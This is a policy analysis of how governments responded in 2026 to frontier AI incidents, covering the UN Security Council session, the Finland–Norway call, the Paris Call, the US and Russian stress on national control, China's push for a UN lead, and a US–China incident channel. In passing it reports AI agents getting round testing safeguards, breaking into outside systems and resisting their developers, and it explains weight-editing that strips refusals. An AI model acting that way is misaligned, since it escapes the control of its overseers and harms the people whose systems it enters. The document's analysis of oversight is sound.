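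Barrot asked states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and establish a global mechanism for AI governance. In diplomacy, "mechanism" can mean anything from a yearly conference to an agency with inspectors. The General Assembly had already created two in 2025, the UN Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance at which governments meet. Neither can make or enforce rules, so Barrot presumably wanted something stronger.

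The UN has the advantage of including the many countries the G20 leaves out. France also has its own reason to prefer the UN, because its permanent seat and veto in the Security Council give it more weight there than the size of its economy or AI industry would.

In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding obligations for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. It wanted to protect young European companies such as Mistral, the leading French developer. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Barrot's speech was a change of emphasis, and the summer's incidents are the most likely explanation. It is also easier for France to call for rules when most of the companies they would restrain are American.

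### The 21 September call, clause by clause

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, drew up the call and launched it as leaders arrived in New York. Stubb said in the press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that people could compete, cooperate or withdraw in dealing with AI, and that cooperation was the right choice. Støre promised to press the matter during the UN's high-level week.

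*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is one page long. It opens with references to AI systems that have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders declare that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and that its development and use must comply with international law. They then make three demands, one to companies, one to governments and regional organisations, and one to UN members.

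The leaders called on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The wording does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. A company can impose a rule on its own staff, but it can also drop that rule when a competitor gets ahead. A lasting obligation has to come from a legislature, and the demand to companies does not include a call for legislation.

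It is also unclear whether the independent evaluation has to happen before release. On a strict reading, only the testing does, so a developer could test a model in-house, release it, let outsiders examine it a month later and plausibly say that it had done what the leaders asked. "Sufficient access" is also vague. Evaluators who can only type questions into the finished product will learn much less than those who can read internal records or try a version without its safeguards.

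The call set out three tasks for governments and regional organisations, which were to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and evaluations they trust. Sharing incident reports is important because a report that OpenAI files with American officials is of no use to a hospital in Nairobi or Riga unless those officials pass it on. But wide sharing can also spread the details of a weakness before it is fixed, so a working system would need rules on who receives what, and when. The call includes no such rules and does not define a serious incident. The request about expertise probably helped to attract signatories such as Kenya and South Africa, since few countries have anything like Britain's AI Security Institute.

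The leaders asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that governments fix in advance, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen or to carry out AI research without people. Nobody currently has a duty to convene governments when a laboratory's model crosses such a threshold. An institution with that duty would still depend on the rest of the call, because companies run most of the tests. It would learn the results only if companies let evaluators in and governments passed reports on.

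"Enable verification" is a cautious phrase, because an institution could enable verification by publishing methods or accrediting inspectors without inspecting anything itself. In the press release, Stubb went further than exploring the idea and encouraged UN members to act so that such bodies would exist.

None of the demands limits what companies may build. A week later, Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, addressed this omission in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), which called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. Among the call's sponsors, Støre came closest to this when he said in the press release that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The leaders did not include that statement in the text they signed.

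### Who signed it

The call had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- Security Council members in 2026: Denmark (Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen), Latvia (President Edgars Rinkēvičs) and Bahrain (Foreign Minister Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani).
- Other European countries: Estonia (Prime Minister Kristen Michal), Finland (President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo), Germany (Chancellor Friedrich Merz), Iceland (Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir), Ireland (Prime Minister Micheál Martin), Moldova (President Maia Sandu), the Netherlands (Prime Minister Rob Jetten), Norway (Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre) and Spain (Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez).
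- Countries elsewhere: Australia (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese), Canada (Prime Minister Mark Carney), Kazakhstan (President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev), Kenya (President William Ruto), Singapore (Prime Minister Lawrence Wong), South Africa (President Cyril Ramaphosa), Türkiye (Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan) and the United Arab Emirates (Foreign Minister Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan).
- The European Commission (President Ursula von der Leyen).

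Other leaders could still sign, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries. She listed Britain, France, the United States, China, Japan and India among the AI powers that had not signed. Russia had not signed either, so the call had none of the five governments that can veto a Security Council resolution among its signatories.

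The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The absence is hard to explain by the call's content, since Barrot asked for common rules and a global mechanism two days later. This is speculation, but France may have wanted to look neutral before chairing a session that the Americans were due to attend, or it may already have been planning its own text.

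Most of the signatory countries use frontier models but do not build them, although Canada has Cohere and Germany has Black Forest Labs. Their leverage comes from their markets, above all the EU's, where the Commission already has legal powers.

### Denmark, Greece and Latvia

Searches found no account of what Denmark, Greece and Latvia said in the Council on 23 September. 尚 and 谭 outline the permanent members' speeches but not those of these three. The three governments' other actions give some idea of their views, but less reliably than the speeches would.

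Denmark's prime minister and Latvia's president had signed the 21 September call. Before the session opened, both countries had therefore publicly backed mandatory testing, shared incident reports and a study of a new institution. Denmark had also supported Slovenia's joint statement of December 2025.

Greece did not sign the call at launch, but that is weak evidence that it opposes the call. It supported Slovenia's statement, and in April 2025 it co-hosted an informal Council meeting on safe and trustworthy AI with France and South Korea.

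All three countries apply the AI Act, so they already have binding rules on testing and incident reporting and would give up little by accepting similar rules at the UN. But von der Leyen's signature does not settle their position, because the Commission president cannot commit national governments in foreign policy.

Greece and Latvia also had a chance to keep the subject before the Council. The presidency rotates in English alphabetical order, so it passed from France to Greece in October and to Latvia in November. The Council's meeting on AI during Latvia's presidency, on 24 November, dealt with AI and drones in war. That is an understandable priority for a country that borders Russia, but it is quite different from the subject of the call that Latvia's president had signed.

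### Which demands would bind states

The call is a political statement that binds nobody, including the leaders who signed it. It requires no ratification, sets no deadlines and carries no penalty for ignoring it. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, nonetheless describes the demands as "binding safety measures". That description has some basis because the call uses the word "mandatory", but the word applies to companies' testing and creates no duty for states.

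States would be legally required to carry out the demands only under a treaty or a Security Council decision. National laws could bind companies sooner, by requiring testing and independent evaluation or by adopting the common standards. Governments could share incident reports informally, as they often do with warnings about computer viruses. Help with expertise and evaluation is a political aim, and rich countries would probably resist making it a legal duty. Exploring an institution does not oblige anyone to create it. States could later create one by treaty, with power over those that ratify, or the General Assembly could set up a weaker body by resolution.

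A government could support the whole call in good faith without having to change anything at home. The call is useful in practice because it gives negotiators a short agenda that 20 countries have publicly accepted. There is a separate dispute over how to check compliance.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

Seven weeks after the call, Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. They met on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft president Brad Smith took part. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

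Accounts differ on who signed the declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's publication of the text, lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, leaving six states, and includes a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Dutch list deserves more weight because it comes from a government that signed.

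According to that list, Bahrain is the only Council member that backed both texts. Denmark and Latvia signed only the September call, while France and Britain signed only the Paris text. Fifteen of the 20 countries that backed the September call did not sign in Paris, including Germany, Spain, Australia and South Africa. Macron gained the signatures of Japan, Britain and several leading developers.

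According to Stanciuc, Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Macron announced afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities, a claim the list of signatories does not support. The priorities were independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts, and more responsibility for developers.

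The text is several times longer than the September call and covers more subjects. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress-test results. An existing network of government evaluation bodies would help make methods comparable between countries.

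The main differences from September are these:

| Subject | 21 September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory | No specific requirement; standards apply throughout a model's life |
| Independent evaluation | Evaluators receive sufficient access | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Signatories "recognize the value" of common categories and timely sharing |
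| International body | UN members explore an institution to set standards and enable verification | Signatories see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Shutting models down | No provision | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms, including during training and internal use |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Governments commit to secure and confidential channels |
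| Liability for large-scale damage | No provision | Governments recognise the need for clear legal responsibility |

The promise on shutdown is the clearest advance. Unlike the September call, it covers training and internal use, so it would have applied to the July agents. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and the promise covers only operations within the developer's control. Once Mistral or another company publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that determine how the model behaves), the company cannot switch off the copies that other people have downloaded.

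The signatories handled that problem more gently. Developers acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open models, but they did not promise any particular step. Because France has Mistral's interests to consider and is strongly attached to open models, the text probably could not have gone further.

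Whistleblower channels are a useful addition. They address Barrot's worry about incidents that governments never hear of, since employees often know about a failure before any regulator does. Under the commitment, people who raise concerns on reasonable grounds should not fear legal or professional retaliation. Some governments will have to change their employment or secrecy laws to keep this commitment.

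The text is inconsistent on evaluation by outsiders. One passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. The passage for developers is much looser, with companies supporting evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already chooses its own evaluators and decides what they see could sign that without changing its practices.

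The standards are those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. In a country whose authorities have set none, a developer has nothing to comply with. The reliance on national authorities is surprising in a French text, because in September Barrot had asked states to write the rules together within the UN. The Paris Call mentions the UN once, as the host of the September session, and gives it no part in the framework, the incident reporting or the possible cooperation mechanism. On this point France ended up closer to the governments that want each state to decide for itself.

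The Paris Call is weaker than the earlier text on obligations and institutions, but it is more detailed and it brought in companies. The weaker terms may have been needed to get the signatures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could sign a promise to support evaluation where appropriate more easily than a demand for mandatory testing, and Britain and Japan had not joined the stronger text. But Barrot had justified the Council session partly by pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised better security and then lost control of their models. France now has more promises from the same two companies, with no penalty for breaking them.

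CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, complained that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which a developer would have to stop. CeSIA had helped organise an appeal in September 2025 for governments to agree on such "red lines" by the end of 2026, but seven weeks before that deadline the Paris signatories had not named any.

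France has followed a similar course before. In November 2018 Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of voluntary principles that about fifty states and hundreds of companies and other organisations initially supported. The United States joined in 2021, while China and Russia stayed out. In 2020 France and Egypt led a proposal for a permanent UN forum on how states should behave in cyberspace, and in July 2025 UN members agreed to create one. A voluntary text signed with companies can therefore lead to a UN mechanism, which would fit Barrot's description of the Council session as the first stage of a regulatory effort that will take time but is "irreversible". However, UN members agreed to the cyber forum almost seven years after the Paris Call, and the norms that states discuss there are still voluntary.

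## The United States and Russia: decisions kept with national governments

The United States and Russia told the Council that decisions about controlling AI should stay with national governments. This agreement is the most important part of their statements because either country can veto a binding resolution. The American government took this position because it did not want international rules to slow its companies down, and Russia because it did not want the West to write the rules.

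### Kratsios's statement

Michael Kratsios spoke for the White House. According to 尚 and 谭, he said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, reports a broader objection, that fast development was no reason to restrict AI through international controls. Such controls could let the work continue and require as little as reporting accidents.

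His warning about global governance supports the broader reading, because in the text published by the US mission to the UN, the warning covers dialogue "in this forum and in others". The other forums presumably include the General Assembly's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the G20, where Britain hopes to reach agreement on its standards.

The important word in the warning is "drift", because few governments were proposing a world regulator for AI in September 2026. Governments might start with a common definition of an incident, then need an office to collect the reports, and its staff might later want access to the models. International commitments have grown this way in other fields. The UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding targets for cutting emissions, but five years later its members agreed at Kyoto on binding targets for rich countries. The United States ratified the convention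 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

News accounts of the speech give more of his conclusions than his reasons, which he had explained more fully at the AI summit in India in February 2026. There he argued that policy centred on safety and speculative risks protects the largest companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also thought that central control in the name of safety could make it easier to use AI for tyranny.

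Kratsios left room for some cooperation, since his warning about where dialogue might lead assumes that dialogue will continue. The administration has been most comfortable with deals between governments, such as its AI defence partnership with Britain and the arrangement with China described below. In September 2025, President Trump also offered to lead an international effort, telling the General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States was therefore willing to help check compliance with an existing treaty under its own leadership, but not to give an international body authority over American AI companies.

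### The case for national control

The American position has practical grounds as well as commercial ones. Only a government with jurisdiction over a developer can order it to stop training a model, seize its records or prosecute its managers. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is mainly the US government. A UN agency would still have to work through that government, and it would need years to recruit people who understand the systems.

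International rules also mostly restrain the governments that obey them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. A pause on frontier AI could fail the same way. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a satellite image can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If American companies stopped and others carried on, the governments least willing to keep their promises would end up with the most capable systems.

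Another argument is that rules delaying or restricting the best models could leave defenders worse off. Hospitals and software companies need capable models to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do, and Hugging Face used AI to defend itself in July.

Kratsios's point about competition also deserves some weight. Altman and Amodei both asked the Council for common testing methods, and their companies can afford to meet almost any standard governments are likely to adopt, while a start-up with twenty employees may not be able to.

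These arguments work well against a global authority with the power to license or stop models, but they are much weaker against a common form for incident reports, because the form would leave every decision about OpenAI with American officials.

The case also assumes that the national government will use its authority over AI. In January 2025 Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. During the week of the Council session he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that this contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. If Washington keeps the authority and does not use it, people in other countries get no protection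 from either level of government.

### From Blinken to Kratsios

American policy was very different when the United States convened the Council's second meeting on AI in December 2024. Secretary of State Antony Blinken began with benefits such as new drugs against resistant bacteria and better forecasts of natural disasters. He then warned that hackers could use AI to make attacks more destructive and harder to trace, and that repressive governments were using it to target journalists, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. These dangers came mostly from people misusing AI, and loss of control was not yet the main subject.

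The Biden administration was comfortable using the UN for AI governance. In Britain's statement at the same meeting, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in this area and mentioned the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Washington had drafted that non-binding resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. In September 2024 the United States also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which binds states that ratify it. The United States had not done so when Trump took office.

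Kratsios announced the US break with the UN on AI governance in a speech to the Council in September 2025 that lasted less than five minutes. *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* reported that he said the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international organisations to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He favoured national sovereignty and cooperation between statesmen instead. The Lexington Institute, in its sympathetic commentary *Kratsios On AI*, took him to mean that the UN would never dictate American AI policy.

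The policy soon affected how the United States voted. In August 2025 the country had let the General Assembly create the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate said that the panel went beyond the UN's competence. The panel can only assess evidence, so the administration's objection to global governance extends to bodies that cannot make rules.

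By September 2026, rejecting global governance was settled policy for this administration, but a future president could return to Blinken's approach fairly quickly because no law prevents it.

Kratsios had new evidence to answer in 2026. A year earlier he could treat loss of control as speculation. This time he spoke after Bengio and the heads of companies whose agents had broken into outside systems, but he reached the same conclusion. The British and French governments had moved towards stricter oversight after those incidents, while his statement shows that the incidents had done little to change the administration's view of international rules. His wording was a little softer than in 2025, because he set a limit to dialogue where he had earlier issued a flat rejection. This change may not mean much, but an agreement with China followed two days later.

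### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington on 23 September 2026, the day of the Council session. The White House announced the results on the evening of 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an agreement to set up an AI Dialogue, in which the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The list also includes a tariff deal.

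The American text is nearly identical, apart from the vocabulary. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". Here "super intelligence" means AI in general, rather than the usual meaning of a system far more capable than people. That could cause confusion in an agreement about incidents, where each side needs to know which systems the other is talking about. The dates also differ slightly, with China scheduling the next exchange "in November 2026" and the White House "by November 2026".

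The published terms require very little of either government beyond taking part in an exchange of views and helping to set up the channel. The terms do not define an incident, name the offices that will run the channel or set a deadline for using it. Neither government promised to report anything. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing could send a warning through the channel, but the agreement would not require it to. The terms also place no duty on companies, and a government can only pass on what its companies have told it.

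The United States and China may have discussed something more ambitious than the channel they agreed to open. Before the summit, their economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The channel could still carry such warnings, and the details may follow in later talks. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that some experts thought the new working contacts could stop problems from escalating.

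The AI arrangement resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline gave the two leaders a fast and reliable link but did not oblige either of them to use it. In 1971 the two governments added a duty to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI arrangement includes no such duty. A link is also useful only if someone answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

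A channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company lost control of an AI agent during a test and the agent began attacking servers in Shanghai, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American machines and might reasonably suspect an intelligence agency. A message saying that the attack was an accident, with technical details to help stop it, could keep them from retaliating. But they would have to believe it, and a government that had ordered an attack might send the same message. Regular talks between technical staff would help by giving Chinese experts a better idea of what an accidental attack looks like.

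The arrangement is consistent with the American rejection of global governance. It creates no institution, gives no third party a say, and lets Washington decide what to disclose. The Center on International Cooperation described it as a narrow deal on a different scale from the UN's processes, which are open to all countries. China accepted it while also asking for a larger UN role, so the two governments could agree to it without agreeing on global governance.

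Washington's agreement with Beijing to have a channel between them is harder to reconcile with the idea that national control is enough. Washington would not need the channel if each government could contain AI failures within its own borders. By agreeing to it, Washington accepts that China, at least, may need to hear about an incident quickly. The agreement does not help Australia, whose health statistics site an OpenAI agent had entered.

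### Repkin's statement

Alexander Repkin, a deputy permanent representative to the UN, spoke for Russia. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI quoted him at length in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He accepted that AI carries risks and said that the main way to reduce them is to keep the technology under human control. But he said that states decide at the national level what form that control takes in practice. He also criticised the French paper circulated before the session, because he thought it counterproductive to discuss AI only in terms of risk when it can also be reliable, safe and fast.

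His examples of human control were surprisingly specific:

- making a system more reliable and better able to tolerate faults;
- reducing the types of target it may attack;
- limiting how long, where and on what scale it operates;
- intervening in time and switching it off.

Most of this list comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. A limit on types of target makes no sense for a coding agent at OpenAI. The last item applies to frontier models, since timely intervention is what failed in July. Limits on the scale and duration of a task would also have helped. But Repkin mostly answered a different question from the one France had asked, and said little about how a state should control a commercial model that resists its developer.

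He also said that states should find and reduce errors in algorithms and data, and should prevent breaches of international law when they develop or use AI. Russia did not object in principle to multilateral dialogue, including on military uses, as long as it was inclusive, based on consensus and held between states. It also wanted all countries, especially those in the Global South, to have fair and non-discriminatory access to AI technology.

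These conditions suit Russia. Under consensus, it can block a text in any forum, even where it has no formal veto. Inclusive talks would bring it into discussions that Western hosts have excluded it from since it invaded Ukraine. An intergovernmental process would keep companies and independent scientists away from the decisions, which matters to Russia because it has no leading frontier developer. Fair access is a reasonable demand from a poor country that cannot afford computing power, but it would also help Russia, which is under Western export controls on advanced chips.

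### Russia's doubts about the Council

At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject. Dmitry Polyansky, then Russia's first deputy permanent representative, said that AI needed a professional, scientific discussion, which might take years and was already under way in specialised forums.

Repkin repeated the doubt in a milder form. He did not oppose holding the meeting, but he said the civilian and military uses of AI were so complex that they belonged in specialised forums. He named two, and said AI-assisted cyberattacks should go to one of them, the Global Mechanism, the UN's new forum on cyberspace, which France itself had wanted.

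He said autonomous weapons should stay with a group of government experts in Geneva that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to him, the group had adopted a consensus report in early September 2026 with a working definition of such weapons, shared understandings of how international law applies to them, and parameters for human control. He presented this as proof that the Geneva forum works and said undermining it would be unwise. Neither forum is clearly responsible for a model that escapes during a company's own tests. The cyber forum comes closer, but it deals mainly with how states behave.

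Repkin's statement put much more emphasis on who sits on the Council than on expertise. He said that Western countries predominate there and might impose a self-interested approach to keep their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to make themselves heard. He is partly right. Those three regions have about three-quarters of the UN's members but held eight of the fifteen seats in 2026. However, the six NATO members then on the Council could not reach nine votes alone, and Russia could veto any binding rule they proposed. The West could use a meeting to shape the debate, but it could not impose rules on Russia through the Council.

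Repkin also complained that Western states hold closed summits on the military use of AI and do not invite most developing countries. Russia was left out of the first summit, at The Hague in 2023. His description is less accurate for the next one, in Seoul in 2024, which more than ninety countries attended.

Russia has been less consistent about the danger of AI than about which forum should handle it. In September 2025 Polyansky told the Council that a race to outpace rivals with a technology "not yet fully known or controllable" could create existential risks, as the arms race had done (TASS, *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*). A year later Repkin thought France was dwelling too much on risk. The two statements are consistent if Russia's real objection is to American dominance. A warning about an AI race puts the blame on the leading country, whereas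 a French paper about risk could lead to rules that Russia would also have to follow.

### Where the two governments differ

Russia and the United States can easily end up voting together. In November 2025, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, they were among only five countries to vote against a resolution on autonomous weapons. They could also block a binding Council resolution on frontier AI for unrelated reasons.

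The United States and Russia disagree about the UN. Russia wants to move discussion of AI to other UN forums, where Russia is harder to outvote, and it voted for the scientific panel that the United States opposed. It has also promoted binding rules when it could shape them. The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, began as a Russian initiative. Russia can accept international rules if states agree on them by consensus, while the Trump administration objects to global governance of AI even when nearly every other country supports it.

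The United States and Russia disagree more about who should have the technology. The administration called its 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race", an ambition Polyansky had criticised. It encourages friendly countries to buy American chips, models and software, and restricts what rivals can obtain. Accepting Repkin's demand for non-discriminatory access would require the United States to stop treating friendly countries and rivals differently, which is a central part of its policy.

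The United States and Russia also differ on the role of companies. Washington wants private developers to lead and government to stay out of their way, while Repkin wanted an exchange between states. "National control" can therefore mean that a government leaves most choices to companies or that it directs them closely. If the two countries worked together, they would probably disagree once they tried to write a proposal of their own rather than oppose someone else's.

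### Failures that cross borders

Critics of national control say that AI failures can spread beyond any one government's jurisdiction. Bengio told the Council that loss of control was a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). The Australian case illustrates the problem. Australia can protect its own websites and prosecute people within its territory, but it has no inspectors in OpenAI's laboratories and cannot order the company to change how it tests an agent. If the agent runs on servers abroad, Australia must also rely on someone else to switch it off.

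Kratsios's supporters can fairly reply that a well-run American regulator would protect Australians too, without a world body, because it would deal with the failure at its source. But the United States receives most of the income and strategic advantage from its AI companies, while the harm from an accident may fall anywhere. American officials therefore have less reason to pay for safety than the world as a whole would. Chinese officials are in the same position with Chinese companies. Countries that build no frontier models have little influence over either government.

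National control is weakest for models whose weights are public. The developer's government can regulate the original release, but dozens of other governments may each be responsible for some of the copies. These governments would at least need to warn one another about any problems they find.

But harm that crosses borders does not settle how much international authority is necessary. Governments already share virus warnings without a world regulator. Bengio's argument strongly supports prompt incident reports in a common format. It gives weaker support to international licensing, which would need further evidence that national regulators had failed or could not act in time. Washington has already accepted a channel for incidents with its main rival. It could offer the same to Australia and other countries whose systems American agents have entered, without giving any international body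 power over American companies.

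## China, Pakistan and the other elected members: a UN lead and equal access

China and Pakistan wanted international rules on AI, and they were as concerned about who would write the rules as about what the rules would prevent. They asked for the UN to lead and for every country to have access to the technology. The Democratic Republic of the Congo similarly complained about standards written elsewhere. Unlike the other two, China has leading AI developers of its own. It cannot buy the best American chips, but it is one of the main suppliers of models that anyone can download.

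### Fu Cong's statement

Fu Cong asked the Council to give development and security equal weight, so that safety rules would leave countries room to build and buy AI. Much of his speech was about trade. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, he said that every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services based on its own needs and the market. He objected to exclusive "small circles" and to pressure on countries to take sides. Jiemian's *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a sharper version, in which he said such groupings politicise technology and help a few powers monopolise it and pursue "digital hegemony".

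He did not criticise any country by name in these accounts, but the United States fits the description. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in December 2025 it formed Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. China does not fully follow the principle of free choice either. In 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large Chinese companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips.

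Fu also opposed blocs on safety grounds, saying they would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together, which would endanger everyone. This argument is persuasive for incident reporting, which depends on comparable reports, but it has little to do with the summer's break-ins, in which the agents easily connected to other people's systems.

Fu spoke of "endogenous" AI risks, which arise from the technology itself, and "derivative" ones, which follow from its wider effects. China's AI Safety Governance Framework uses similar terms, and its 2025 version covers loss of control. Fu wanted governments to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and to crack down on terrorists and criminal gangs that misuse AI. For military systems, he asked governments to avoid an arms race and leave the final decision to humans.

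The News International reported that China also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight. This is an easy request for Beijing because Chinese developers already answer to the state. As reported, Fu did not ask for testing before release or for outside experts to examine models, which were the main demands on companies in the 21 September call.

His support for open-source AI also has a commercial side, since open models bring China users and engineers who know its software. An open-source model is usually one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps the training data private. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published such models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best ones on their own servers. A hospital in Karachi can run a Chinese open model on its own computers without sending patient records abroad or worrying that a foreign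 company will cut off its access.

### The Council or the General Assembly

Fu supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI worldwide. He wanted developing countries to have more representation and governments to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. He said the resulting global framework, backed by broad consensus, would help protect international peace and security. In the reported speech, he did not say which UN body should do the work or ask the Security Council to adopt anything.

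China's record suggests that it prefers the General Assembly. It drafted the Assembly's July 2024 resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries with skills, data and computing power. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote and with American support. That December, China and Zambia launched a group of governments at the UN to work on the same subject. In May 2026, Fu told the group that AI was profoundly important to the UN's 2030 development agenda (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026).

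China has never ruled out a role for the Council, however. In 2023 Fu's predecessor, Zhang Jun, proposed that the Council study the impact of AI in conflict, in a speech that a database of AI policy documents lists as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*. The request was modest and concerned war rather than commercial models. In December 2024 Fu complained to the Council that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide and that a few countries should not determine how the world governs it, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

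Most likely, China is content for the Council to discuss AI but wants negotiations to happen where developing countries have more seats. In the Council's November debate, Fu again called the UN the main channel without singling out the Council, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

France had also asked for common rules within the UN, so two permanent members agreed on where to write them. Barrot's priority was control, while Fu also wanted to protect each country's right to acquire the technology. If a framework needs "broad consensus", meaning nearly everyone's agreement, it is unlikely to send foreign evaluators into Chinese laboratories against Beijing's wishes.

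### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Fu told the Council that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been set up in Shanghai. He called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, also in Shanghai. China gave it three tasks at the time: to promote joint innovation, to help developing countries catch up, and to align national strategies, rules and technical standards. Fu's request to the Council for aligned strategies, rules and standards was almost the same as the third task.

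Pakistan is a founding member. According to accounts of their speeches, neither Fu nor Dar listed the other members or mentioned any power to bind governments, inspect laboratories or stop a company from releasing a model. The tasks China announced would not need such powers. They are closer to the work of the OECD, which compares policies and drafts principles, than to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. An organisation of this kind has only the authority its founding agreement gives it, and only over states that join.

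WAICO's voting rules will matter a good deal. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded and which opened in 2016, has been fairly conventional, though many governments expected it to be a tool of Chinese foreign policy. China still holds about a quarter of the bank's votes, enough to block the most important decisions. If WAICO gives China similar weight, Congo's complaint about standards designed elsewhere will apply to it as well.

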